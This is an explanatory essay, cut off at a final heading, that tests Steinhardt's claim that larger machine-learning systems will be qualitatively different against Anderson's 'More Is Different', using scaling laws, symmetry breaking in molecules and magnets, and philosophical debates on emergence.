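# Will larger machine-learning systems be qualitatively different? Anderson's "More Is Different" as an argument

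## The claim that larger systems will behave in new ways

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes down. For more than a decade, researchers have improved these programs largely by making them larger. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) argued in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* that much larger systems will do what today's systems do better and will also do new kinds of things. He published the post on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 11 January 2022. He took his slogan from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that cannot easily be inferred from knowledge of single particles.

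The claim matters for AI safety because researchers can experiment only on systems that exist. If later systems differ in kind, some of their failures will have no counterpart in the systems now available for testing.

### What a network learns, and what "larger" means

The systems in question are neural networks, which pass their input, such as text turned into numbers, through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers that training can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers write this algorithm but not the rules that the finished network follows, and they often do not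 know what those rules are.

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, is first trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if it was one. Training reduces the average of these penalties, which is called the training loss. At this stage the model has no separate goal for arithmetic or translation. It gains any skill at them by learning to predict better, and researchers measure that skill with separate tests, called downstream tasks.

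Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training, which is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that training computation for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. It also describes a shift that came after the 2022 argument. Since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from further training after the first stage and from extra computation when the system is used, so a more capable system need not have more parameters.

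Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls in a strikingly regular way as scale rises. It follows a power law in parameters, in data and in computation, and some of the trends hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this sort is a scaling law. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes a floor in the formula, which for parameters then looks like this:

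L(N) = L∞ + A / N^α

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the loss. L∞ is the floor, which exists because no model can predict text perfectly, and researchers fit A and α to models they have already trained. If α is 0.075, doubling the parameters multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 2^−0.075, or about 0.95. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that each doubling of model or dataset lowers the loss by only a few percent. The curve is still very useful, because a laboratory can fit it on small, cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. The fits also help a laboratory decide how to divide its spending between model size and data. Under the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues obtained, ten times the computation is best used on about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data.

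The word "law" overstates the status of scaling laws. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that physical laws have centuries of precise experiment behind them, while the exponents of scaling laws are not necessarily universal. Zhao adds that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism.

A limit that matters more for Steinhardt's argument is that the formula forecasts the loss, which is an average over a vast number of tokens, very few of which come from, say, long addition. The average can fall by a few percent whether the model remains unable to do long addition or becomes good at it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, though it adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. Steinhardt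 therefore doesn't need to dispute scaling laws, because every new model could have exactly the loss they predict and still have an ability that nobody forecast.

### Two outlooks on the future of machine learning

Steinhardt uses "emergence" for a qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" for the cases in which the change is sharp. His definition of emergence covers both sharp and gradual changes. His examples from outside computing include uranium, which suddenly starts a chain reaction once enough of it is in one place, and a growing economy, in which workers gradually specialise.

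Steinhardt aims the argument at a way of thinking he calls Engineering, which he contrasts with one he calls Philosophy. In the opening post of his series, the Engineering approach draws on experience with past and present systems and focuses on problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but look likely to grow. The Philosophy approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that no present system could act out. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In law, someone taking the Engineering approach might ask how to regulate self-driving cars, while someone taking the Philosophy approach might ask whether using AI in judicial decisions could undermine liberal democracy.

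Both labels are loose, and many engineers and philosophers would not recognise themselves in them, but the argument needs only the difference in method. Forecasters who take the engineering approach measure a trend and extend it. Steinhardt's sympathies lay mostly with this approach, but he thought machine learning relied on it too heavily. Replying to a reader, he guessed that the field's default when making predictions is 95 percent empiricism and 5 percent philosophy. He recommended something nearer to half and half, and put himself at 70 to 30 in favour of data.

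### The argument step by step

*More Is Different for AI*, his introduction to the series, summarizes the argument in a few sentences. The argument has the following steps, including one that the summary omits.

1. Increases in scale have already produced qualitative changes in machine learning.
2. Qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases are common in other fields, such as physics, biology and economics.
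3. So further increases in scale will probably produce further qualitative changes in machine learning.
4. A forecaster who extends measured trends will tend to miss changes of this kind.
5. So current trends are a poor guide to how later systems will behave.

The move to step 3 is an induction, and Steinhardt treats it as one. His evidence for step 1 is four episodes, from the cheap storage that made learning from data practical to networks that suddenly generalise late in training. In the *Appendix* to the series he concedes that extrapolating from four data points is "pretty sketchy" and that a reader could suspect him of picking cases to fit a story. He therefore turns to other sciences for a prior, an estimate of how common such changes are that he can form before looking at machine learning. He says that forming this prior changed his view about as much as the four episodes together.

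For step 2 to help, networks only have to belong to a broad class of systems, including materials, cells and economies, in which growth often brings something new. Nothing in Anderson's account of particles has to hold for networks. This is easier to defend than a claim that networks obey the physics of phase transitions, but it lends less support, because a list of cases in which growth brought something new does not show how often that happens. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the cases in which growth brought nothing new, and these are easy to find. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, gives volume, mass and electric charge as properties of a whole that are the sum of the properties of its parts.

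Steinhardt gives a second argument for step 5. The intervals between his four episodes shrink, so anyone who believes in extending trends should extend that one too and expect trends to break more often. In this sense, he writes, pure extrapolation defeats itself as a tool for prediction. This is a neat reply to a committed extrapolator, but it has little force against someone who thinks four episodes are too few to make a trend. Steinhardt also grants in a footnote that his list probably suffers from selection bias and recency effects.

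### Four claims under one slogan

Step 4 is the least secure part of the argument, and the slogan hides the weakness because "more is different" can mean any of four things:

- Novelty: the larger system has a property or an ability that the smaller ones lack.
- Abruptness: the change takes place over a narrow range of scale.
- Unpredictability: someone who knew the smaller systems could not have foreseen the change.
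- New concepts: the ideas that served for the smaller system are not enough for understanding the larger one.

Writers on emergence disagree about which of these characteristics it requires. McKenzie defines it by novelty alone and notes that nobody has established whether the other characteristics are necessary or sufficient for novelty. He gives examples in which novelty and abruptness occur separately. Water's density jumps when it boils, but a liquid can also turn into a gas without any jump if pressure and temperature are changed along the right path. McKenzie concludes that liquid and gas differ only in degree, so boiling is abrupt but produces nothing novel. Glasses do acquire new properties as they cool, but through a smooth crossover.

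He also distinguishes between senses of unpredictability. A new property may be unpredictable because scientists could not calculate it solely from the parts and their interactions, or because nobody predicted it before its discovery. (A third sense, the sensitivity of chaotic systems to their starting conditions, matters less here.) Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, surprised physicists, and theorists later explained it with the help of earlier experimental results. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2011) goes further in *Less is Different*, arguing that emergence is compatible with reduction, so a property can be new and still follow from the theory of the parts.

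In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell emphasize new concepts. They say emergence requires that a short description in a few large-scale variables can replace a long one in terms of the parts, as when engineers describe a fluid by its bulk properties and ignore the molecules. They don't require an abrupt change. Work on language models mostly takes a different approach. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common definition in this work adds unpredictability and the size of the improvement to the older definitions. A sudden leap in a test score would satisfy that definition, but it would not be enough to show emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it.

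McKenzie and Steinhardt mean different things by "novelty". McKenzie compares a whole with its parts. No single weight in a network can form a sentence, so by his test the grammar of even a small language model is emergent. Steinhardt compares a large system with a smaller one of the same type, so grammar doesn't count as new in a large model if small models already have it. Evidence that networks can do things their individual weights can't therefore doesn't support Steinhardt's forecast.

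A growing town shows that some of the four claims can be true while others are false. In a village of two hundred people, one man mends roofs, builds tables and digs graves. At twenty thousand there are roofers, cabinetmakers and undertakers, and at some point there is enough work for a full-time piano tuner. The town now has something new, but the change isn't abrupt, because the trades separate one at a time over decades. It also wouldn't surprise anyone who had visited a larger town. The need for new concepts is a matter of degree. Words like "trade", "wage" and "labour market" help describe the town and would have had no use in the village, but a patient observer could still follow the town household by household.

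Steinhardt's argument needs novelty, since without it later systems would not be qualitatively different. It also needs a limited kind of unpredictability, in which extending curves measured on smaller systems does not reveal the new behaviour. Later in the series he recommends thought experiments as a way to foresee new kinds of failure, and he holds that well-chosen experiments on current systems can teach a lot about future ones. Neither would be much use if no method could anticipate the new behaviour, so a stronger claim of unpredictability would weaken his case. New concepts would give him a reason to spend more time on Philosophy, but his argument does not require them.

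The claim of January 2022 does not require abrupt change either. Abruptness matters more for another thesis in *More Is Different for AI*, that some failures might appear too quickly for developers to wait and fix them as they occur. Even that thesis depends on speed in time, and a change that is gradual as scale increases can still happen quickly. If training computation grows fivefold a year, an ability that takes a tenfold increase to develop goes from absent to complete in about seventeen months.

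Step 4 faces a difficulty because emergence, as Steinhardt defines it, guarantees only that something new appears, and it can appear gradually. Gradual cases count in favour of step 1, but they also provide intermediate measurements that a forecaster can extend. A town clerk who had recorded the number of separate trades each year could have projected the number for a population twice the size and come close, but could not have told from that curve that one of the new trades would be piano tuning. Similarly, a scaling law predicts the next model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. Whether trends are a poor guide therefore depends a good deal on which of the two a forecaster wants to predict.

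## Anderson's 1972 argument

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) defended his field, the physics of solids and liquids, against colleagues who thought it had no fundamental problems left. He made no forecast. The essay appeared in *Science* on 4 August 1972, when he was on the staff of Bell Telephone Laboratories, and grew out of a lecture he gave in California five years earlier.

### Why knowing the laws is not enough

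The view Anderson opposed came from a passage by the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who divided basic research in two. "Intensive" research looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research uses known laws to explain phenomena. Weisskopf counted high-energy physics and a good part of nuclear physics as intensive, and solid-state physics, plasma physics and perhaps biology as extensive. Anderson had recently heard a leading materials scientist quote the passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics. The speaker wanted the audience to accept that the field had few or no such problems and that only extensive science remained, which he seemed to equate with designing devices.

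Anderson accepts reductionism, by which he means that everything, including minds and bodies, obeys the same simple laws, and that physicists know those laws well except under extreme conditions. He rejects constructionism, the further belief that someone who knows the laws could work out the rest of the world from them. McKenzie makes the same point with chess, where learning the rules does not turn a beginner into a grandmaster.

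Anderson argues that the number of particles and the complexity of their arrangements prevent us from working out a system's behaviour from fundamental laws. The behaviour of a large collection of particles is not a simple extrapolation from the behaviour of a few. His argument concerns ordinary matter, which obeys the same electrodynamics and quantum theory whether there is a molecule of it or a ton. He sets aside phenomena that obey different fundamental laws at different sizes, as when astronomers need general relativity to describe the cosmos.

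Anderson arranges the sciences in a hierarchy, in which the basic objects of each science obey the laws of the one below. Elementary particle physics is at the bottom. Above it come many-body physics (the study of large numbers of interacting particles, including solids), chemistry, molecular biology and cell biology, with psychology and the social sciences near the top. He argues that no science is just an application of the one below it, because at each stage "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations are necessary". Here he makes two of the four claims that the slogan can cover: that large systems have new properties, and that scientists need new concepts to understand them. He brings in abrupt change only when he discusses infinitely large systems.

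Anderson concluded that research at any level of the hierarchy of sciences can be as fundamental as particle physics. He defended this view again in *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson, 1991), replying to two physicists who had written in *The New York Times* that fields outside particle physics only apply fundamental laws known since the 1920s. If broken symmetry is not fundamental, he asked, what is it? Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "fundamental" and who should get research money. Anderson's claim about construction doesn't depend on the dispute, since a result can be hard to derive whether or not anyone calls it fundamental.

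### From ammonia to crystals

The essay's main evidence is a series of molecules, beginning with ammonia, which Anderson had worked with as a graduate student. Chemists draw the ammonia molecule as a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen end is negative and the hydrogen end is positive, which gives the pyramid an electric dipole moment. This puzzled Anderson, because a professor was teaching him at the time that nothing has a dipole moment.

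The professor's exact claim was about stationary states, which do not change with time. A stationary state must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. The relevant laws don't distinguish left from right, or a pyramid from its mirror image, so a stationary state can't contain more of one than of the other. Ammonia satisfies this rule because the pyramid does not last. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens about 3 × 10^10 times a second, turning the molecule inside out each time. It does this by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets past a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The stationary state is an equal combination of the two pyramids and has no dipole moment.

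Anderson then moves to heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, or phosphine, has phosphorus in place of the nitrogen and is twice as heavy as ammonia, and he put its inversion rate at a tenth of ammonia's. In phosphorus trifluoride, where fluorine replaces the hydrogen, nobody had measured any inversion, though in theory a molecule prepared in one orientation would invert in a reasonable time. Sugar has about 40 atoms. Living things make sugar molecules that all spiral in the same sense, and these never invert, either by tunnelling or through heat at ordinary temperatures. Anderson writes that the symmetry laws have been "not repealed, but broken". The symmetry is no longer useful for a single sugar molecule, but it is still visible in a large batch, since a chemist who makes sugar near thermal equilibrium gets on average as many left-handed molecules as right-handed ones.

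The flipping rate collapses because of the way it depends on the barrier. For a simple barrier the rate contains a factor of roughly

e^(−2w√(2m(V − E)) / ħ)

where w is the width of the barrier, V its height, m the mass that has to cross it, E the energy available and ħ a constant of quantum theory. All the properties of the molecule are in the exponent, so moderate changes in them have enormous effects. If the factor is one in a thousand, doubling the exponent makes it one in a million, and quadrupling it makes it one in a trillion.

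Phosphine shows how steep this is, and the essay gets its flipping rate wrong. Physicists detect tunnelling by the small gap it opens between two energy levels, which is proportional to the flipping rate and measured in inverse centimetres. For ammonia, *Perspective* (2013), an article on molecular spectra, gives a barrier of 2,023 and a gap of 0.8 in these units. That gap corresponds to about 2.4 × 10^10 flips a second, close to Anderson's figure. For phosphine, *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule* (Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko, 2016) uses a barrier of 11,130 and calculates a gap of 10^−10 or less, which is at most about three flips a second. Nobody had observed the gap in more than eighty years of trying. McKenzie cites a larger estimate, 10^−8, but even then Anderson's "one-tenth" of ammonia's rate is too high by a factor of millions. In the same 2016 calculations, exciting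 phosphine's bending vibration to its ninth level, at an energy of about 8,500 in the same units, reduces the remaining height of the barrier and increases the gap to 0.62.

The correction strengthens the claim that the rate collapses, but it also highlights an awkward feature of the series. Ammonia, phosphine and phosphorus trifluoride differ in mass and barrier, but each has four atoms, so "more" in the title's sense begins only with sugar. Tunnelling also doesn't stop at any particular size. A molecule counts as left-handed or right-handed once it takes longer to flip than anyone can wait, and a chemist could plot the flipping time and extrapolate it. Someone who had fitted the formula to light molecules would have correctly predicted that heavy ones keep their shape.

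McKenzie adds that large molecules also keep their shape because of contact with their surroundings. If the gap is tiny, even weak outside disturbances destroy the combination of the two forms and leave the molecule in one of them. The same happens to ammonia in a warm or dense gas, so chemists can usually treat it as an ordinary pyramid.

The series ends with crystals. Many crystals consist of repeated units that each have a dipole moment, all pointing the same way, because that arrangement has the lowest energy. The opposite arrangement has the same energy, but the crystal is so large that no thermal or quantum process would convert one into the other within the age of the universe. This is broken symmetry in its full sense, because the laws allow both directions equally and the actual crystal has only one. Broken symmetry also makes the crystal rigid. Since the atoms have lower energy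 when they keep fixed positions relative to each other, a push on one face moves the whole block. Anderson regards this rigidity as the model for other collective behaviour, including superconductivity.

### What Anderson inferred

Anderson draws three inferences from these cases. The first is that symmetry, by which he means the existence of different viewpoints from which a system looks the same, is very important in physics. The second is that a piece of matter can have an unsymmetrical internal structure even when its total state is symmetrical. He challenges the reader to start from quantum mechanics and predict the inversion of ammonia without using the pyramidal shape, which no stationary state has.

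Anderson's other example of hidden structure is the atomic nucleus. Until about twenty years before the essay, physicists pictured it as a featureless round ball. Then they realised that some nuclei behave like footballs or plates, which shows in the energies they absorb and emit. The discovery needed no new law, but Anderson thinks it would have been extremely hard to derive from the old ones. A handful of particles whirling about each other has no definite shape. A football shape is exactly defined only in the limit of infinitely many particles (N → ∞), which a real nucleus merely approaches. Anderson says that a physicist with only the fundamental laws and a computer could not deduce the shape, because that would require "two impossible things", solving the problem for infinitely many particles and then applying the solution to a nucleus with a finite number.

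The remaining inference is that the state of a very large system need not have the symmetry of the laws that govern it, and usually has less. Empty space is the same at every point, but a crystal has atoms in some places and gaps in others. Anderson writes that in the limit of infinite size, matter undergoes "mathematically sharp, singular" phase transitions into such states.

Anderson's most striking evidence that these states are hard to foresee is superconductivity. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed for about 30 years before anyone explained it. Unlike the facets of a crystal, the broken symmetry in a superconductor is not visible. The delay is good evidence against constructionism as a working method, because some very able physicists tried and failed. It is weaker evidence that the task was impossible, since John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity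 in 1957 using those same laws.

### A magnet that is sharp only at infinite size

*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009), whose title is a homage to Anderson's essay, works through the standard example of a phase transition, the Ising model of a magnet. In this model, each atom on a grid has a spin of +1 (up) or −1 (down). Two neighbours have lower energy when their spins agree, and heat disturbs the agreement. The laws of the model treat up and down alike. The quantity of interest is the average spin, m, which is 0 if ups and downs balance and 1 if every spin points up.

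A single spin in an outside magnetic field h (measured relative to the temperature) is up with a probability proportional to e^h and down with a probability proportional to e^−h. Its average is therefore (e^h − e^−h) / (e^h + e^−h), a function that mathematicians call tanh h. In a magnet each spin also responds to its neighbours, which fluctuate. The mean-field approximation, due to Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss, replaces the neighbours by their average, so that they act like an extra field of strength m·Tc/T. Here T is the temperature, and Tc is a constant that depends on the strength of the interaction and the number of neighbours. With no outside field, the average spin must then satisfy

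m = tanh(m·Tc/T)

One way to solve this is to guess a value of m, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. At a temperature 10 percent above Tc, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.43, then 0.37, then 0.32, and the sequence falls to zero, so the magnet has no magnetisation. At 10 percent below Tc, the same guess gives 0.505, then 0.509, and rises to about 0.53. A guess of 0.1 rises to the same value, and negative guesses go to −0.53. Zero still satisfies the equation, but it is unstable. The threshold is at Tc because tanh of a small number is nearly the number itself, so each round multiplies a small m by about Tc/T, which is less than one above Tc and more than one below it.

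This equation shows broken symmetry, because nothing in it distinguishes up from down, yet below Tc the magnet has to be in one state or the other. The change at Tc is sharp but continuous. Above Tc, m is exactly zero, and below Tc it grows from zero, reaching about 0.17 at 1 percent below, so the curve has a corner at Tc. m does jump if someone holds the magnet below Tc and slowly reverses an outside field. At 0.9Tc, for example, it goes from −0.53 to +0.53 as the field passes through zero.

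No finite magnet has such a corner or jump. Physicists calculate the properties of a magnet from a sum with one term for each possible arrangement of its spins, and each term varies smoothly with temperature and field. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, from which they calculate the magnetisation. Only an infinite sum can have a corner or jump. At a meeting in 1937, the participants could not agree whether this kind of sum could produce a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

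A rough calculation shows how closely a finite magnet imitates an infinite one. If a block of N spins at 0.9Tc is treated as one large spin that points up or down as a whole, its average magnetisation in a field h is m = 0.53·tanh(0.53·N·h). With a hundred spins, m rises gently from −0.42 to +0.42 as the field goes from −0.02 to +0.02. With 10^20 spins, the number in a small speck of iron, the same change takes place over a range of field 10^18 times narrower, and no instrument could distinguish the slope from a jump. Butterfield describes the same behaviour, in which the slope near zero field gets steeper as N grows and becomes infinite only in the limit. Time matters here as it did for ammonia. With no outside field, a small magnet switches between up and down and averages zero over a long enough period, while a large one gets stuck in one direction.

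The mean-field formula has a defect that matters for Anderson's argument. It does not depend on N, so it predicts a phase transition in a magnet of any size, and also in a one-dimensional chain of spins, where there is none. Kadanoff calls the false prediction for small systems a "grave failure". The formula shows what broken symmetry looks like, but the argument about finite sums shows that a strictly sharp transition requires an infinite system. Kadanoff summarises this as "more is the same; infinitely more is different". Every real magnet and glass of water is finite, so its transitions are not perfectly abrupt, only too steep to distinguish from the idealised case.

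### A limit in principle or in practice

Anderson's claim that nobody can construct the large from the small could mean that the calculation is too hard or that no calculation would succeed. His wording mostly suggests the first. He says the nuclear shapes would have been "extremely difficult" to derive and calls synthesis "all but impossible". In a later remark that McKenzie quotes, he says that one will not find the rigidity of solids in the simple laws themselves, "although it is a consequence of them".

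Philosophers call the two readings weak and strong emergence. McKenzie, who attributes the terms to David Chalmers, explains that a property is weakly emergent if predicting it from the parts is possible in principle but too difficult in practice, and strongly emergent if predicting it is impossible even in principle. Mark Bedau has used "weak emergence" more narrowly, for behaviour that follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulating them step by step. Anderson's essay does not contain the word "emergence", which he first used in print in 1981. His reductionism fits the weak kind, because a calculator without limits could in principle derive any property that follows from the laws. His passages on infinitely many bodies are harder to classify, and some readers have taken them to mean that prediction is impossible even in principle.

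Anderson's challenge about ammonia can be tested, at least for small molecules. Chemists usually simplify the quantum equations by treating the light electrons and the heavy nuclei separately, and several philosophers have argued that this assumes the molecular shape it is supposed to explain. McKenzie disagrees. A solution of the full equation gives a probability for every arrangement of the nuclei, and for most molecules the probability has a single peak, which is the molecule's shape. For ammonia it has two equal peaks, one for each pyramid, so the symmetrical solution already contains the pyramid without anyone assuming it. McKenzie reports that Lang and colleagues did such a calculation for an ion made of three deuterium nuclei and two electrons, treating all the particles alike, and obtained the triangle that experiments show. The ion is much simpler than sugar, and chemists already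 knew its shape, but the result counts heavily against the idea that molecular shape cannot be derived, even in principle.

The practical limit has held up much better. According to McKenzie, experimenters discovered most new states of matter without any prediction from theorists, even though theorists knew the microscopic laws the whole time. His list includes superfluid helium, antiferromagnets, quasicrystals and the quantum Hall states. Theorists did predict topological insulators, which conduct only at their surfaces, and the condensation of dilute atomic gases into a single quantum state. But in every successful case he names, they started from an effective theory, a simplified description that leaves out most of the detail, and not from the full equations for a material of given chemical composition. This supports Anderson's claim about construction, but it also shows that theorists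 can sometimes predict new states by first guessing which few variables matter.

Butterfield holds that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some reference class, such as the system's parts or smaller versions of it. On his account, one theory reduces to another if its claims can be deduced from the other theory together with suitable definitions. The two seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds no content and so should never produce anything new. Butterfield's answer is to take the limit first. In each of his four examples, which include fractals and phase transitions, a theorist lets N go to infinity and then deduces behaviour that no finite member of the series has. The magnet fits this pattern, since the corner at Tc is absent for every finite N but can be rigorously deduced for infinite N.

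If Butterfield is right, the first of Anderson's "impossible things", solving a problem with infinitely many bodies, can sometimes be done. Lars Onsager solved the Ising model exactly for an infinite two-dimensional grid in zero field, and the infinite case is often easier than a finite one because it has no edges. The model is far simpler than the fundamental laws, so Onsager's solution does not fully meet Anderson's challenge, but it shows that infinity itself does not prevent deduction.

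Butterfield's second claim matters more for learning about real systems. He argues that a weaker but still vivid form of the novelty already occurs at finite N, and that only this weaker form is physically real. A speck of iron is a magnet for every practical purpose, although by the strict definition it has never undergone a phase transition. A series of finite systems of growing size can therefore show signs of how the largest will behave, just as the slopes steepen in the small magnets, but researchers may not know what to measure.

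### Weinberg's reply

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg was the best-known opponent of Anderson's view. He testified to Congress in favor of the Superconducting Super Collider, a very expensive particle accelerator, and Anderson testified against it. Weinberg set out his position in *Reductionism Redux*, a 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books.

Weinberg separates reductionism as a programme for research from reductionism as a view of nature. As a programme, it may be useless. Someone who wants to predict tomorrow's weather does better to think about cold fronts than about molecules. But he thinks it is correct as a view of nature, because air and water vapour give a cold front its character, and chemistry and physics explain why those gases behave as they do. If one keeps asking why, explanations in every science lead back towards a common source, and no principles of chemistry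 or psychology stand on their own. He accepts that life and mind emerge from simpler things and are more interesting than any printout of particle positions, but he denies that the rules they obey are independent truths.

Most of this is compatible with the 1972 essay. Reviewing Weinberg's collected essays in *Facing Up*, Anderson (2002) said he agreed with 99 percent of Weinberg's opinions, but held that the structure of science is "more web than tree". Ideas such as irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution connect distant sciences and do not depend on the details of the underlying particles. Broken symmetry is the best example, because theorists took it from superconductivity into particle physics, where Weinberg himself used it to help unify two of the fundamental forces.

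The web and the tree can both be right. An idea that applies to both a magnet and a quantum field cannot be true because of the details of either, but it may still follow from the laws that govern each. Anderson and Weinberg hardly disagree about prediction. Weinberg's weather forecaster knows where the explanations end and still works with cold fronts, which is exactly the position Anderson describes.

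### Properties that no procedure can compute

In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) read Anderson as claiming that some large-scale laws cannot be derived from microscopic ones even in principle. They thought his examples largely speculative, and offered a proof to try to turn the practical limit on such derivations into one of principle.

The proof uses the Ising model again, this time with interactions that repeat in identical blocks across an infinite grid. It starts from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update in step by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Some of these, including the Game of Life, can carry out any computation that a computer can. Gu and colleagues designed small blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement performs a logical operation. If an outside field fixes the spins along one edge as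 the input, the spins on the opposite edge give the output in the lowest-energy state. The blocks fit together into a lattice in which each layer holds the next time step of the automaton, so the lowest-energy state of the infinite lattice records a computation that runs for ever.

Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A later theorem extends this to practically every question about what a program outputs. To apply this to something a physicist would measure, Gu and colleagues added "magnifier" blocks, large patches of spins that are all 0 or all 1 according to the value of one cell. The average magnetisation of the lattice then shows what fraction of the automaton's cells are alive, which depends on how the computation turns out. No procedure can therefore work out the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions,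 because it would also answer questions that Turing's result and the later theorem rule out. Gu and colleagues also infer that for some particular lattice there is no proof of what the magnetisation is.

This looks like strong emergence, but only for infinite lattices. Gu and colleagues concede that most scientists would regard the behaviour of any finite system with finite energy as computable. They reply that physicists can't understand real matter without concepts such as phase transitions, which also apply only in the infinite limit. That is a fair point about understanding, but it doesn't show that the behaviour of real magnets is impossible to predict, and Butterfield's point that only the finite behaviour is real counts against that claim. The proof also concerns a class of lattices as a whole, including some constructed for the proof, and physicists have solved many periodic lattices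 without trouble.

A later result of the same kind does apply to finite systems. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) reviews a proof about two-dimensional grids of quantum spins, in which each system again encodes a program. If the program never stops, the grid's lowest energy is at most −1/2 at every size. If it stops, the lowest energy is at least +1/2 at every size above a threshold related to the program's running time. With enough computing power, anyone could calculate the energy for a given size. If a formula gave, for every such system, a size above its threshold, if it has one, then calculating the energy at that size would show whether the program stops. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this, so no rule can always choose a large enough size to test. This comes closer than anything in Anderson's essay to a proof that small systems can fail to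 reveal what larger ones will do. But the result concerns the worst case, and gives no reason to think that systems nobody designed for the purpose behave this way.

### How far the physics reaches

Anderson tries to extend his argument from crystals to more complex systems. He considers matter that carries information, such as DNA, whose repeating structure has elements that vary from one unit to the next. He next considers regular pulses in time, which are common in living things, and then the specialisation of parts for different functions. He acknowledges that he is piling speculation on speculation, and adds that at some point one has to stop talking about decreasing symmetry and talk about increasing complication. Physicists have a theory of which symmetry breaks in magnets and superconductors and what follows, but Anderson offers no comparable equation for cells or societies. His closing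 illustration from economics is an exchange in which Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different and Hemingway replies that they have more money.

Anderson also warns that there may be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in the simplest many-body and chemical cases and how it appears in truly complex biological and cultural ones. The one parallel he allows is that the relation between a system and its parts is "intellectually a one-way street". Taking a whole apart can be very fruitful, as when biologists traced heredity to biochemistry, but building it up from its parts is hardly ever possible. This is a general remark about method and does not depend on broken symmetry.

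## Whether the physics argument applies to trained networks

Anderson warned that studying crystals might reveal little about living things and cultures. Neural networks resemble living things and cultures in at least two ways, because they take in information from outside and their parts come to do different jobs. Anyone using his essay to support a forecast about machine learning therefore first has to show which parts of the argument apply to neural networks.

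### Atoms and weights

Physicists can describe a magnet briefly because its atoms are alike, so one interaction strength and one temperature cover all of them. In a network, training sets each weight separately, to a value that depends on the training text. Krakauer and colleagues emphasise this contrast. They call crystals and gases "knowledge-out" systems, in which many simple, nearly identical parts produce complex structure. Organisms, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which draw their structure from a complex environment. Such systems can still show emergence. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. But anyone who claims emergence in a knowledge-in system has to identify both the local mechanism and the large-scale result, because the environment may have supplied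 the result.

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, plays this contrast down. He treats a network as a large number of identical parts, because every artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal by the same simple rule. His description of the rule is accurate but leaves out the weights. A copy of a trained language model with random weights has the same neurons as the original but can't write a sentence.

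Crystals and trained networks also differ in what drives them. A crystal settles into an arrangement of low energy, and nobody chose what its energy depends on. Training also minimizes a number, but developers choose the loss and the data. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, which is a collective effect of its silicon and oxygen atoms. Krakauer and colleagues point out that this effect was never a target of design or learning. Engineered products also have properties that their parts lack, but people rarely call these emergent, because the engineers were aiming at them. Language models fall somewhere between quartz and engineered products. Nobody sets out to teach them addition in the first stage of training, but a model that can add will make better predictions about text full of sums. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that training on language may in effect program such skills into the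 network. They argue that the more information about the world language contains, the weaker the case for emergence.

Anderson's main obstacle, that nobody can follow so many particles, doesn't exist for a trained network. Anyone who has the weights can calculate everything the network does by running it. But researchers have no way to work out its abilities without running it, or before training. Havlík suggests there may be no such way, and networks may be weakly emergent in Bedau's narrow sense. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single weight by about 10^−10 before training could have as much effect as starting with entirely new random weights.

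That sensitivity affects which network training produces much more than how well the network performs. Scaling laws could not work if every tiny change at the start of training greatly changed the loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared these laws to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. So a property that nobody can derive from the neurons may still be easy to predict from smaller networks. Steinhardt's argument requires smaller networks to be a poor guide to larger ones, and the difficulty of working upwards from neurons doesn't show that they are.

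### Size is not temperature

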